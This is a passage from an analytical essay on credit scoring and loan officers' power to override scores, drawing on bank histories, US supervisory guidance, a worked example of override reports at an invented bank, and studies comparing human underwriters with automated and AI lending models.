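Some resistance had more to do with expertise. Fair Isaac's analysts claimed that they could use their method to identify good applicants from the files, without claiming to know themselves which applicants were good. This was awkward to tell someone whose job depended on that knowledge. When women in Durand's samples repaid better than men, several credit executives were surprised and suggested that some other factor explained the difference. Durand tested occupation, at least for the bank loans, and found that it did not explain the difference.

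Office staff had less to lose and seem to have been more indifferent than hostile. A retired Fair Isaac executive recalled that clerks did not particularly want to help the visiting analysts because they had their own work to do. Some credit men, like Cowan, welcomed a scientific approach as long as it covered the whole loan. They may have objected less to statistics than to a scorecard that left out most of what they did.

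### Why business lending kept judgement longer

Banks studied a firm's accounts in detail before lending to it, but consumer lenders in Durand's time asked for only a few facts about income and debts. Most of their loans were for under $500, and a thorough investigation could easily have cost more than the lender would earn. A $200 investigation, for example, would cost 0.2% of a $100,000 business loan but two-thirds of a $300 personal loan. Consumer lenders already made quick decisions from a short form, so a scorecard replaced less analysis than it would have in business lending.

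The statistics also work better with small loans. Durand advised lenders to study at least 200 good and 200 bad cases. If 2% of loans go bad, a lender has to make 10,000 loans to get 200 bad ones. Household Finance made that many in about a week. A bank that makes 300 business loans a year would need 33 years, and the economy would have changed greatly by then. Businesses also differ from one another more than wage earners do, so a bank may learn little about lending to shipbuilders from how bakers repaid.

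Poon puts more weight on Fair Isaac itself. The *Credit Management Handbook* was mainly for firms that sold goods to other firms on credit, and it described much the same difficulties with policy and staff. She argues that if competition had been enough to produce scoring, scoring should have appeared in every kind of credit, but it appeared early in the kind that Fair Isaac worked on. This is a fair objection to explaining scoring by competition alone, but the company had good reasons to choose that kind of credit. A former executive said that it concentrated on credit scoring because it could sell the same kind of solution repeatedly, which was easier where lenders made thousands of similar loans.

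Software did eventually reach business lending, as it had by 2011 at the European bank whose loan officers could still change a company's rating.

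## What happened to the power to override once scores arrived?

British branch managers lost much of their lending power before their banks had a score that could replace them. A former manager told Vik that Midland moved lending from its branches to area offices between 1980 and 1983. The bank did not start scoring business loans until about 1990. In between, staff at the area offices made the loan decisions that branch managers used to make. Scoring later made it harder for anyone, in the branch or above it, to disagree with the result.

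### Lending leaves the branch

In 1979, an internal Lloyds report that Vik quotes proposed scoring personal loans so that senior clerks could handle them, and predicted that the bank would eventually centralise those loans.

Midland made the change abruptly, retiring many branch managers and putting their assistants in charge as "service branch managers". One man who later ran such a branch looked after personal customers and perhaps half a dozen businesses that borrowed about £5,000 each, while the area office dealt with the rest. Business customers disliked this, and in the early to mid-1990s Midland closed the lending centres and gave the work back to the branches. One manager remembered a security van arriving with boxes of files on about 200 businesses he knew very little about. The branches had regained the authority to lend without the knowledge that used to go with it. By the early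 2000s the bank had taken business lending out of the branches again.

Barclays and Lloyds changed more gradually. They mostly grouped branches into clusters, often when a manager retired, and moved business lending to the larger branches.

Managers interviewed at the time gave a more positive account. For *The Changing Lending Role of Managers in the Financial Services Sector*, Hughes (1992) interviewed 36 managers at a large bank and a large building society, and concluded that managers were becoming more important as branches did more business. The changes seemed intended to make better use of managers' time. Vik's interviewees were looking back, many after losing their jobs. But the bank in Hughes's study did not yet score business loans, so its managers had not faced the change that Vik's interviewees minded most.

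### From advice to instruction

Few managers objected to scoring personal loans. Barclaycard had used a central score since 1966, and managers mostly found small personal loans dull. One manager said that with so many new customers, the banks could not have coped without scoring unless they had charged moneylenders' rates.

For business loans, Midland began with a manual scorecard and replaced it around 1993 or 1994 with software that asked a series of questions and returned a pass, a refer or a fail. At first the result was only advice. Barclays introduced a similar program, Lending Advisor, in 1994. A manager there told Vik that he could override a no, but that he would be in trouble if the loan then went bad, so "you didn't override it".

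His reasoning holds even for a manager who is very good at judging borrowers. Suppose he wants to approve 20 applicants the score rejected, and he is sure that 19 of them would repay. If he approves all 20, the bank may well come out ahead, but he will be blamed for one bad loan and probably get no thanks for the other 19. If he refuses them all, nobody will ask him about it. A bank can therefore leave the power to override in its manual and still remove most of it by how it treats the people who use it.

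HSBC, which had bought Midland, went further. By 2002 it trusted its business score for loans of up to £100,000, and it cut a layer of managers who had made loans of that size. If an applicant failed the score, even a manager with enough lending authority could not approve the loan. One manager who lost his job said this could happen to a business that had banked there for 30 years. In the same period, a manager at a rival bank in his town had an authority limit of £30,000, but only for loans that passed the score, so the limit no longer showed how far the bank trusted the manager's judgement.

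According to Vik, banks restricted overrides because they had better data and more confidence in it, and because they wanted uniform lending, which overrides prevented. They also blamed the loan interview for many of the bad debts of the 1980s and 1990s. Some managers agreed that the computer had information they lacked. One from Barclays pointed out that a database could show the usual range of profit margins for each type of business across the country, so an applicant outside that range had to explain why.

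The exact dates are somewhat uncertain because they come mostly from memory, and *The computer says no* warns that interviews of this kind are unreliable for chronology. The sequence is better supported, since Vik cites D. B. Edelman, who described the same move from advisory towards compulsory scoring at the Bank of Scotland. Managers who made only large business loans kept their discretion because those loans were above the scoring threshold.

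### Who answered for a bad loan

In about 1982, after Barclays had begun scoring personal loans, one of its managers refused some applicants who had passed, because he knew their history and thought the repayments would be too much of a burden. The bank told him off for these refusals, known as high-side overrides. When he explained what he knew about the customers, it told him that this was not relevant.

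The bank had a case, since a manager who turned away good customers on a hunch cost it money. But he was also considering whether the loan was good for the customer. A score built from good and bad loans could not show that the manager was wrong about that, because it counted a borrower who repaid every instalment as a success, even if the borrower did so by going without things he needed.

Another manager, from Midland, said that when a scored loan defaulted, "you were protected" from the branch's point of view, because the loan had passed the score at the time. Banks knew that this appealed to staff. When the Bank of Scotland group introduced scoring at one of its subsidiaries, management said a major advantage was that staff would not be accountable for the bad debts that scoring caused.

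It was fair to stop blaming managers for decisions they no longer made. Midland had once cancelled managers' signatures for bad lending, and it would have been harsh to do that to someone who had only typed in the answers. But the new rules made it easiest for managers to agree with the computer every time. A manager who approved an applicant with a passing score was safe whatever happened. One who approved an applicant below the cut-off took the blame for any default, and one who refused an applicant above it could be reprimanded for lost business.

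Sales targets pushed in the same direction. They were loose in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s some managers had daily calls asking what they had sold. Targets could also distort a manager's own judgement, and managers had not always used their old discretion carefully. One Midland manager took over a branch from a colleague reputed to be the best in the region, and in his first year got rid of well over £1 million of lending that he did not want.

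Responsibility for scored loans moved to the people who chose the scorecard and the cut-off. They answered for the default rate across thousands of loans, so they could do their job well without ever hearing about a customer whom scoring had served badly. The staff who met that customer often could not help. A former HSBC manager said that clerks without lending experience could not explain a refusal because they did not know the reason. Even a Barclays manager of the 1980s called the system "magical" and said he knew only that he fed it information and got an answer. One Midland manager told a member of his staff to stick strictly to the score, to come to him if in doubt, and never to tell customers that the system had refused them, so the customers presumably thought that the person in front of them had made the decision.

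### TSB's local banking

When TSB relaunched in 2013 as a bank separate from Lloyds, it promised to bring local banking back to Britain but did not restore branch managers' power to lend. "The branch manager cannot overrule central credit decisions", said its chief executive, Paul Pester, in City A.M.'s *TSB's lending decisions aren't that local after all*. He called this a deliberate choice, arguing that TSB could lend more, to more people, by using its data on 4.6 million customers than by relying on branch managers.

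Pester gave no figures, and as chief executive he had a reason to present the policy as generous. His argument is still plausible, because a manager who has seen a few hundred borrowers may refuse an unusual one out of caution, while a bank with data on thousands of similar people can estimate roughly how many will repay.

TSB offered explanations instead of overrides. Its chief risk officer, Neeta Atkar, said staff would tell refused applicants what might get them approved, such as closing credit cards they did not use. This is more help than the Midland clerks could give, but it works only for people whose problem is something the score measures. Applicants with a good reason for a bad record are still refused, though they get an explanation.

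### How supervisors expect banks to control overrides

Other lenders kept the override, and American supervisors have written down how they expect banks to control it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of them. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose chapter on approving loans dates from March 2007, sorts overrides into three types:

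- An informational override rests on a fact that the score does not include.
- A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain applications.
- An intuitional override rests on somebody's judgement instead of the score.

A manager who learns that a shopkeeper is about to lose his lease can make the first type of override, while one who only has a bad feeling about the shopkeeper makes the third.

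Banks usually put in writing who may approve an exception, according to the OCC's *Retail Lending*, a handbook for examiners. They typically set monthly limits on exceptions, by number or value, and look more closely when the total reaches a threshold. Many also attach a code to each exception loan, and the FDIC tells examiners to check whether a bank drops or changes these codes, because that could make it harder to see how the exceptions turned out. The OCC says management may enforce the policy more strictly if the exceptions perform badly, or change the policy if they perform well.

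Small banks with simple business generally track only low-side overrides. That makes sense if they mainly worry about bad loans, but they would have no record of refusals like the ones at Barclays.

Supervisors are wary of large numbers of overrides. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of the manual, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off at all. It accepts a temporary rise, for example while staff get used to a new scoring system. On the trade website BankersOnline, a lender asked whether examiners looked for discrimination once overrides passed 10 per cent. The reply was that OCC examiners reportedly used that figure, but that it was not in their written procedures and could change at any time.

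Very few exceptions can also be a warning sign, because staff can't break a rule that only asks them to lend sensibly. The FDIC says a lack of exceptions may indicate a policy too general to set clear limits.

### One month at an invented bank

Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 applications in March. Its cut-off is 200, and it limits low-side overrides to 5 per cent of the applicants who score below that. The monthly report begins like this:

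| Score | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 180 | 250 | 2 | 248 | 2 low-side |
| 180 to 199 | 150 | 22 | 128 | 22 low-side |
| 200 to 219 | 140 | 102 | 38 | 38 high-side |
| 220 or more | 460 | 450 | 10 | 10 high-side |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **576** | **424** | **72** |

Under the formulas in the FDIC's manual, the low-side rate is the number of people approved below the cut-off divided by the total number below it, which gives 24 out of 400, or 6 per cent. The high-side rate is 48 out of 600, or 8 per cent, and the overall rate is 72 out of 1,000, or 7.2 per cent.

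The bank made 24 low-side overrides, which broke its own limit of 20. If it had set the limit at 5 per cent of approved loans, the 24 overrides would have been within it, at 4.2 per cent of 576. A supervisor who reads only the percentages could easily miss this difference.

Most of the overrides, 60 out of 72, are within 20 points of the cut-off, where one would hope to find them. The bank expects to make very little on a borrower who only just passes, so one extra fact can reasonably change the decision. The two approvals below 180 need more explanation. If 20 points double the odds of repayment, as they commonly did on Fair Isaac's scales, someone at 175 has less than half the odds of someone at 200.

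The second half of the report gives the reasons:

| Reason recorded | Low-side | High-side |
|---|---|---|
| Information outside the score | 9 | 12 |
| Policy rule | 5 | 30 |
| Judgement | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **24** | **48** |

If the 30 refusals under a policy rule were all of people whose income was too low for the loan they wanted, the underwriters had no real choice about them. Without those 30, staff overrode 18 of the 600 passing scores, or 3 per cent, and the high-side rate of 8 per cent would mostly reflect a rule that head office wrote.

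The ten low-side approvals by judgement are more interesting. If the bank has four underwriters and one of them made eight of the ten, a supervisor would want to read those eight files. That underwriter may be doing favours, may get the hardest cases, or may be unusually good at spotting borrowers whom the score undervalues. The supervisor can't tell which from the report. They would need to know how the loans turned out, to judge whether overrides improve on the score, and which applicants were approved despite low scores, to check for bias.

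Overrides also make the scorecard harder to test. When the bank later checks how people who scored 180 to 199 repaid, it has records only for the 22 whom underwriters approved, not for the 128 it refused. If the underwriters chose well, the whole score band will look safer than it is, and the bank may wrongly decide that its cut-off is too high.

### Changing the decision without an override

The bank could approve many of the same people in ways that would never appear as overrides.

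The simplest way to reduce the low-side override rate is to lower the cut-off. Suppose 70 of the 150 applicants between 180 and 199 scored at least 190, and 15 of the 22 overrides were among those 70. If the bank lowers its cut-off to 190, those 15 become ordinary approvals, and the low-side rate falls from 6 per cent to 2.7 per cent (9 out of 330), well within the limit. But the bank also approves the other 55, so it takes more risk while its override report improves. The FDIC calls moving the cut-off one of the most common and often the easiest ways to respond when a model's performance slips. It can be the right response, but the decision belongs to whoever sets the bank's appetite for risk. An underwriter who thinks the cut-off is too high cannot lower it for one customer.

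An underwriter can change a decision without an override by changing the inputs. Suppose an applicant has lived at his address for eleven years, but somebody typed one. The underwriter corrects it, the score rises from 192 to 203, and the applicant is approved under the rule. This correction is legitimate and does not count as an override. But an underwriter could also invent the eleven years, much as a clerk could overstate Mrs Hall's takings. If ten of the 24 low-side approvals had gone through this way, the report would show only 14 overrides among 390 applicants, or 3.6 per cent. To detect this, a supervisor would need a log of every change made to an application after the first score. Even honest help could break fair-lending law if a bank helped one applicant improve the information before scoring and did not help others, according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers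 About Applying Credit Scoring Models*.

A policy rule can reject an applicant whatever her score. If a bank rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, an underwriter who approves such an applicant with a passing score of 240 has overridden the policy, not the score. The OCC's handbook keeps exceptions to credit policy separate from score overrides for this reason. A report on score overrides alone would list this applicant as a normal approval. If the bank has automated the rule, the report might also omit the applicants the rule rejects.

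Most large retail lenders send borderline cases to an underwriter. If the bank's policy did this for every applicant scoring between 180 and 219, it would report 12 overrides instead of 72 for the same decisions.

### Machine learning and AI agents

By 2021 some American banks were using machine learning for credit scores, according to the OCC's credit card handbook, though most scoring models still relied on techniques such as regression. In machine learning, software finds the patterns in past loans with less direction from an analyst. By June 2026 the use of AI at banks had spread to credit underwriting, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Its three anonymous sources said that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and were also asking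 about human oversight and "kill switches". Reuters named no lender and did not describe who could overrule a system.

An underwriter who overrides a decision changes the result for one applicant, whereas a kill switch stops the system for everyone. Once it is used, the bank must find another way to decide 1,000 applications a month. A bank that has spent decades replacing experienced lenders with clerks may not have enough people who can do this, so whoever holds the switch would have a strong reason not to use it.

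Language models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, seem to have started further from the loan decision. Banks first used them mainly for productivity and customer service, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*. But *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an article by the law firm Goodwin, quotes the OCC, a bank regulator, as writing that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC also warned that such systems are hard to explain and that methods for checking them are still developing.

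Even modest uses of language models could affect lending. If a model reads an applicant's payslips and fills in her income, it is recording facts that a clerk used to record. An error would change her score but wouldn't appear in any override report.

Overriding a score well is also harder when the model is hard to explain. An underwriter using Fair Isaac's card of eight questions could see that it already gave points for five years in a job, so a steady job gave him no reason to override a low score. With a model that combines hundreds of facts, he may not know whether the score already includes what he has noticed, and he could easily count it twice.

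Formal guidance has since become looser. In April 2026 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which had told banks to review how their overrides performed. The *Retail Lending* handbook was not among the withdrawn documents, so its advice on overrides remains in place. The new guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

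The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, and tells banks to rely on their own risk management for those tools. It also excludes simple rules that have no statistical basis. At the invented bank, the scorecard would count as a model under the guidance, but the rule against recent bankrupts would not, even though the rule gives an applicant less chance. The guidance discusses adjusting a model's output when its performance declines. It does not cover who may override a model's result for a single applicant, or what happens to the person who does so if the loan goes bad.

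*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. The three agencies say they plan to ask banks formally how they use it.

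## Do loan officers' overrides improve on the score?

Banks restricted overrides largely because they trusted the score more than the manager. Whether they were right depends on how often managers knew something useful that the score left out. For applicants near the cut-off, managers needed little extra information to improve on the score.

### What an override has to know

Mr Reed, the invented applicant who scored 215, had repayment odds of about 16.8 to 1, but his lender needed 20 to 1 to break even. Approving him is therefore a good decision only if the loan officer knows something that raises the odds by about a fifth.

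A new fact raises the odds if it is more common among people who repay than among people who default. Suppose the officer hears that Mr Reed's employer has just won a long contract. If this is true of 12 in every 100 such applicants who repay and 10 in every 100 who default, his odds become:

16.8 × 12/10 ≈ 20.2 to 1

That is just enough, provided that the score does not already reflect the contract.

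The officer needs much stronger evidence to approve applicants further down the scale. An applicant at 200 has odds of 10 to 1, so her evidence must double them. At 180 it must multiply them by four, and she probably learns few things in an interview that are four times as common among good payers as among bad ones.

The improvement required near the cut-off is so small that officers can hardly tell from their own results whether they are achieving it. If an officer approves 200 people like Mr Reed and knows nothing special about them, about 11 will default. If she knows just enough to break even, 9 or 10 will. Luck alone often changes the number by three. By the usual statistical standards, a bank would need roughly 10,000 loans of each kind to detect the difference reliably, so an experienced officer may sincerely believe that her overrides work without having good evidence for it.

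### The refusals nobody can check

A bank never learns whether someone refused despite a passing score, like the baker who scored 230, would have repaid. Suppose an officer refuses 48 applicants whose scores imply odds of 30 to 1, and the lender, as before, earns $50 on a good loan and loses $1,000 on a bad one. If her reasons had no bearing on repayment, one or two of the 48 would have defaulted, and her refusals would have cost the lender about $770 on average. If three would have defaulted, her refusals would have saved it $750. Whether she saved or lost the lender money therefore depends on one or two defaults that it can't observe.

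Durand's experimental loans would reveal some of these outcomes, but at a loss. A cheaper method is to assign applicants at random to one of two ways of deciding. Because the two groups are alike at the start, the lender can compare the profits from each without knowing how any particular refused applicant would have behaved.

### Car loans decided by people and by a machine

One of the ten largest American car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013. It then gave each application a 50 per cent chance of going to the machine and sent the rest to its underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans.

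The machine's loans were more profitable, earning about 29 per cent of the money invested, against 26.4 per cent for the underwriters' loans. They carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, in a market where more than a fifth of loans defaulted.

The gap between the machine and the underwriters was widest where underwriters had a reason to get around the lender's rules. Loans to risky borrowers for more than 125 per cent of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate. Lenders bid against each other for a dealer's customers, so an underwriter who wanted to win business did best with risky borrowers whose loans were just under that limit. The underwriters' borrowers in that range were riskier than the machine's but paid lower rates, and after three years the machine's loans there had a default rate 8 percentage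 points lower. The machine's loans were also more profitable by 7.5 percentage points, nearly three times the overall gap.

The final version of *Rise of the Machines* also reports that the underwriters and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but that the underwriters fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex if its outcome was hard to forecast from its characteristics.

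This is strong evidence that the lender was right to automate, but it doesn't test overrides directly, because the underwriters were not correcting the machine's decisions. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that the underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, each with one interest rate, while the machine put the same kinds of facts into an equation. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from finer pricing and not from choosing better borrowers. The profit figures are also per loan made, so they don't count the auctions a lender may lose by asking for higher rates. Only about 7 per cent of the applications became loans.

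The underwriters also worked from applications that dealers sent in, so they could learn little about a borrower beyond what was on the form. The experiment therefore mostly compared two ways of using the same information.

### Entering the data again

Some banks banned overrides. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied one such bank in Europe, using 242,011 applications for consumer loans between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone worse than the cut-off. Loan officers could not overrule the software or add soft information, but they could change the facts they had entered and ask for a new rating.

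The officers had good reason to try to get rejected applicants accepted. A bonus of up to a quarter of their salary depended on the number, size and terms of their loans but not on defaults, and the bank ranked them against each other at least once a week. Getting a rejected applicant accepted was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as a one-step improvement in the rating of someone who had already passed.

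In one application from May 2009, a customer wanted €4,000, and the officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the rating became 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. Finally, the officer put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

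The officer could simply have been correcting mistakes, as the underwriter in the last section did when someone had typed one year for eleven. Berg and colleagues had several ways to tell corrections from manipulation:

- Officers tried again far more often just below the cut-off. Before 2009, when the cut-off was 14, applicants who first received a 14 averaged 2.09 attempts and those who received a 15 averaged 3.23.
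- When the bank moved the cut-off to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved with it. Typing errors would not have followed the cut-off.
- Loans made after quick attempts defaulted more often, as did loans for which the officer had reduced the customer's debts or costs. Officers could simply leave out a debt, while extra income needed a document.

The default rates are the best evidence. Among loans accepted at exactly the old cut-off of 14, 7.09 per cent of those with one or two attempts defaulted within a year, against 12.15 per cent of those with more. The odds against default were about 13 to 1 for the first group and 7 to 1 for the second. A useful override raises these odds, but the borrowers whom officers got approved through repeated attempts had odds little more than half as good as others with the same final rating. Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating predicted default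 and the later change to it did not. If officers had been using the inputs to reflect real knowledge about their customers, the change should have helped predict default.

The bank logged every attempt, but only in one risk system that its risk managers rarely used and most officers did not know about. The main records kept only the last attempt, so the bank's official figures would have shown no overrides and a strict cut-off, even though officers made many of the marginal decisions themselves.

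### Letting lenders adjust the recommendation

Discretion did better in an experiment with people who knew their borrowers. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company that scores businesses for their suppliers. Suppliers lend to customers by letting them pay later, and Credit2B used a neural network to recommend how much credit each customer should get. The suppliers averaged over 7,000 customers each, so they relied heavily on the recommendations, though many could depart from them to some extent.

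At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower a customer's recommended credit, and told them to use it to reflect private information they had. The other half saw no change.

Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18 per cent more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' late payments fell by 13 per cent more than those of the other suppliers' customers, and fewer of their customers' debts went to collection agencies. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also improved by two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

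Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies and private companies that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues conclude that models can now capture some of the information that used to require a relationship. That would leave people with an advantage only where there is very little public information about a company.

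The slider also increased late payments where many suppliers competed for a customer's business. Yet total orders for the suppliers with the slider grew by 68 per cent more than the other suppliers' orders did. These suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, a goal the model did not include. A rise in late payments is a mistake for a bank that only wants its money back, but it may not be for a firm that also wants to make sales.

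The experiment followed payments for only two months, and the system did not save how people moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent. They chose which groups of customers to compare without registering a plan in advance, although a statistical method for finding such groups gave their choices some support. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes it unlikely that the overall improvement arose because better-informed suppliers chose to use their judgement more.

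Earlier research had not settled the question. Costello and colleagues cite Degryse, Liberti, Mosk and Ongena (2013), who found that discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could show. They also cite Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2011), who studied German savings banks and found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans. This result favors discretion if the rule would have refused those borrowers, because officers would then have picked out people who repaid as well as the ones who passed.

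World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014) describes a more demanding test, which compared a group of loan officers with an algorithm that had more than 700 facts about each borrower. The algorithm had an unfair advantage, because its designer had fitted it to how the borrowers repaid, which nobody could have known when making the loans. The officers still added an average of just over $35 of profit per loan, and cost about $11 per loan in pay.

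### Could a rule have made the same changes?

An officer might improve on a score by following a habit that the bank could write down. If so, the bank could add the habit to the score and would no longer need the officer to apply it.

Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, studied managers' overrides at a large American bank that lent to businesses. The bank's scorecard gave each firm a preliminary risk rating from 1 to 15. A manager then reviewed it and set the final rating. Bankers call changing the preliminary rating "notching". The data covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms from 2010 to 2018.

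Managers changed the ratings often. Among firms the scorecard rated 9, they left 7,671 ratings alone, moved 3,133 to 10 or 11, and moved 1,304 to 8 or 7. Predicting no change for these firms would therefore have been right about 63 per cent of the time. Harding and Vasconcelos trained a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the final rating. Across all firms, its predictions matched the managers' ratings in just under 96 per cent of cases.

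The model could use grades for things like the quality of a firm's management, which seem most likely to reflect a manager's personal knowledge. But leaving out these grades and other descriptive facts, such as the firm's industry, reduced its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. A model could apparently use a firm's accounts to work out most of what managers did with their impressions of it.

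This suggests habit more than private knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than the 96 per cent makes it seem. The average firm appears in the data eight or nine times, so unless each firm's ratings were all kept in either the training or the test data, some of the model's accuracy could come from matching firms to ratings it was trained on. Any rule the managers followed would also be complicated, because a simpler model that added up weighted facts, as a scorecard does, matched their ratings only about 53 per cent of the time.

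Harding and Vasconcelos also did not test whether the managers' changes were right. Only 359 loans defaulted, and the bank often renegotiated loans before they got that far. A predictable change may still be a good one. If managers always marked down shops with thin profit margins, and such shops did default more, the managers would know something that the scorecard left out. It would then be sensible to add it to the scorecard, much as Fair Isaac did with lenders' past experience. If the shops did not default more, the managers would be repeating a mistake. The other 4 per cent of ratings could include both the managers' best judgements and their most arbitrary ones, which could be told apart only by whether borrowers repaid.

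The managers also became easier to predict, with the model matching 91.2 per cent of their ratings in 2010 and 96.4 per cent in 2018. The scorecard may have improved, leaving less to correct, or managers may have become more reluctant to disagree with it, like the Barclays manager who did not dare to override a rejection.

### Loan officers who work with AI

Some lenders that automated their decisions have recently returned them to people. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, describe a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province that replaced its loan officers with an AI system in 2021. When regulators capped interest rates, the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and it refused so many that the company struggled to grow. In mid-2023 the company hired new loan officers to make the final decision. The system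 analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The officer reads its report and talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application.

Of the loans these officers approved in 2024, the system had recommended refusing 60.9 per cent. On average they lent about 162,000 yuan where it had recommended 127,000, and charged 14.5 per cent interest instead of 18.2. Under the FDIC's warning about high volumes of overrides, a lender with this many would hardly count as having a cut-off.

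Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned less than the system's recommendations would have, by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. The typical decision made almost no difference to profit, and 52 per cent of decisions increased it, but a small number of very bad ones pulled down the average.

This average is little help in judging whether the officers should have approved the applicants the system wanted to refuse. The system suggested an amount and a rate even when it recommended refusal, and Chen and colleagues mostly calculated its profit as if it had made the loan on those terms, so a default on an officer's override also counted as a default for the system. They also assumed that a borrower who repaid at 14.5 per cent would have repaid at 18.2, which probably overstates the system's profit. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether the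 officers refused people whom the system would rightly have accepted.

Loan officers did better when their written comments recorded soft information, such as a son's willingness to help with the interest or an explanation for a lawsuit. These comments mattered more when officers overrode a refusal. Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the employee who took the application, when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. The largest losses came in complicated cases, such as borrowers with loans elsewhere or in an industry the officer did not know. Tiredness at busy hours and just before dinner had a smaller effect.

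Other experiments tested what information officers need. In Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation of its recommendation. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied when evaluators should disagree with an algorithm that was already very accurate. Lu described the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who could see the main factors behind a recommendation did not disagree much more often than those who could not, but they chose their disagreements better. They tended to overrule the algorithm when its reasons seemed to contradict each other, and their overrides reduced wrongful refusals without adding many bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

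An officer in this arrangement can improve on the algorithm without knowing anything private about the applicant, by looking for faults in its reasoning. This takes a different skill from judging a shopkeeper's character, and it depends on the lender showing her the algorithm's reasons.

### When the past stops being a guide

A model learns from old loans, so it can fail when conditions change suddenly. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) call this danger model risk in *Models behaving badly*, a study of online small-business lenders that relied strictly on data when Covid-19 hit the economy in March 2020.

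Khoei compared automated and human underwriting using records of American car loans. Some lenders automate most decisions above a certain credit score and leave more of those below it to underwriters, so borrowers just above the line are similar to those just below it but more likely to be assessed automatically. Automated underwriting did better in normal times, as Jansen and colleagues would predict. After the pandemic began, the underwriters did better, especially with higher-risk borrowers, whose income was more likely to be disrupted.

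An underwriter in April 2020 could guess that a waiter with a good payment record was about to lose his wages, but the model had no past loans from which to learn this. Many underwriters, and any newspaper reader, could have made the same guess, so a bank could have acted on it by changing its rules for restaurant workers. Underwriters were useful because they could react before anyone rewrote the model. The comparison covers one very unusual shock, so it does not show how underwriters would do in an ordinary recession, for which a model may have past data.

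### Where discretion paid

The car underwriters did worst on difficult loans, while the suppliers with the slider did best with the companies that outsiders knew least about. These results need not conflict, because the two groups faced different kinds of difficulty. It is hard for anyone reading an application to predict whether a car buyer with a low credit score and large debts will repay, and a person is likely to weigh the many facts less consistently than an equation. A supplier has taken a customer's orders, delivered its goods and chased its invoices, so she may have facts that the model lacks. Officers therefore had most to add when they had their own source of information. The slider experiment suggests that this is now possible with fewer borrowers, because fewer have so little public information about them.

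An officer's private knowledge does little to improve lending decisions if her pay rewards her for ignoring it. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a bank that moved some officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Those officers made 31 per cent more loans, and the loans were 15 per cent larger and defaulted 28 per cent more often. The officers also gained more influence over approvals, so the bank was giving more weight to their opinions just when their pay gave them a reason to be too optimistic.

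The Chinese lender did the reverse, and from July 2024 it explicitly counted the default rate of an officer's loans from the previous 12 months when evaluating her. Soft information then improved decisions more than it had before, and personal connections and Friday targets did less harm. Pressure from being behind colleagues did not ease, and complicated cases and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because officers now had more to think about in the same half hour. This was a change over time at one company, so something else may have contributed. But it fits what happened at the European bank, where officers were paid nothing for good loans and learned to get bad ones past the cutoff.

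Whether an officer's good judgement is worth paying for depends on the size of the loan. Suppose an officer reviews 100 applicants like Mr Reed, sorts them into a better half, with odds of 25 to 1, and a worse half, with odds of about 12.5 to 1, and approves only the better half. The lender earns about $9.60 on each of those 50 loans, or $480 in total, so her review is worth about $4.80 per applicant. If she costs $11 per applicant, the lender loses money by employing her. If the loans are twenty times as large and the odds are the same, her review is worth about $96 per applicant, far more than it costs.

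## Did discretion or rules do more to produce discrimination?

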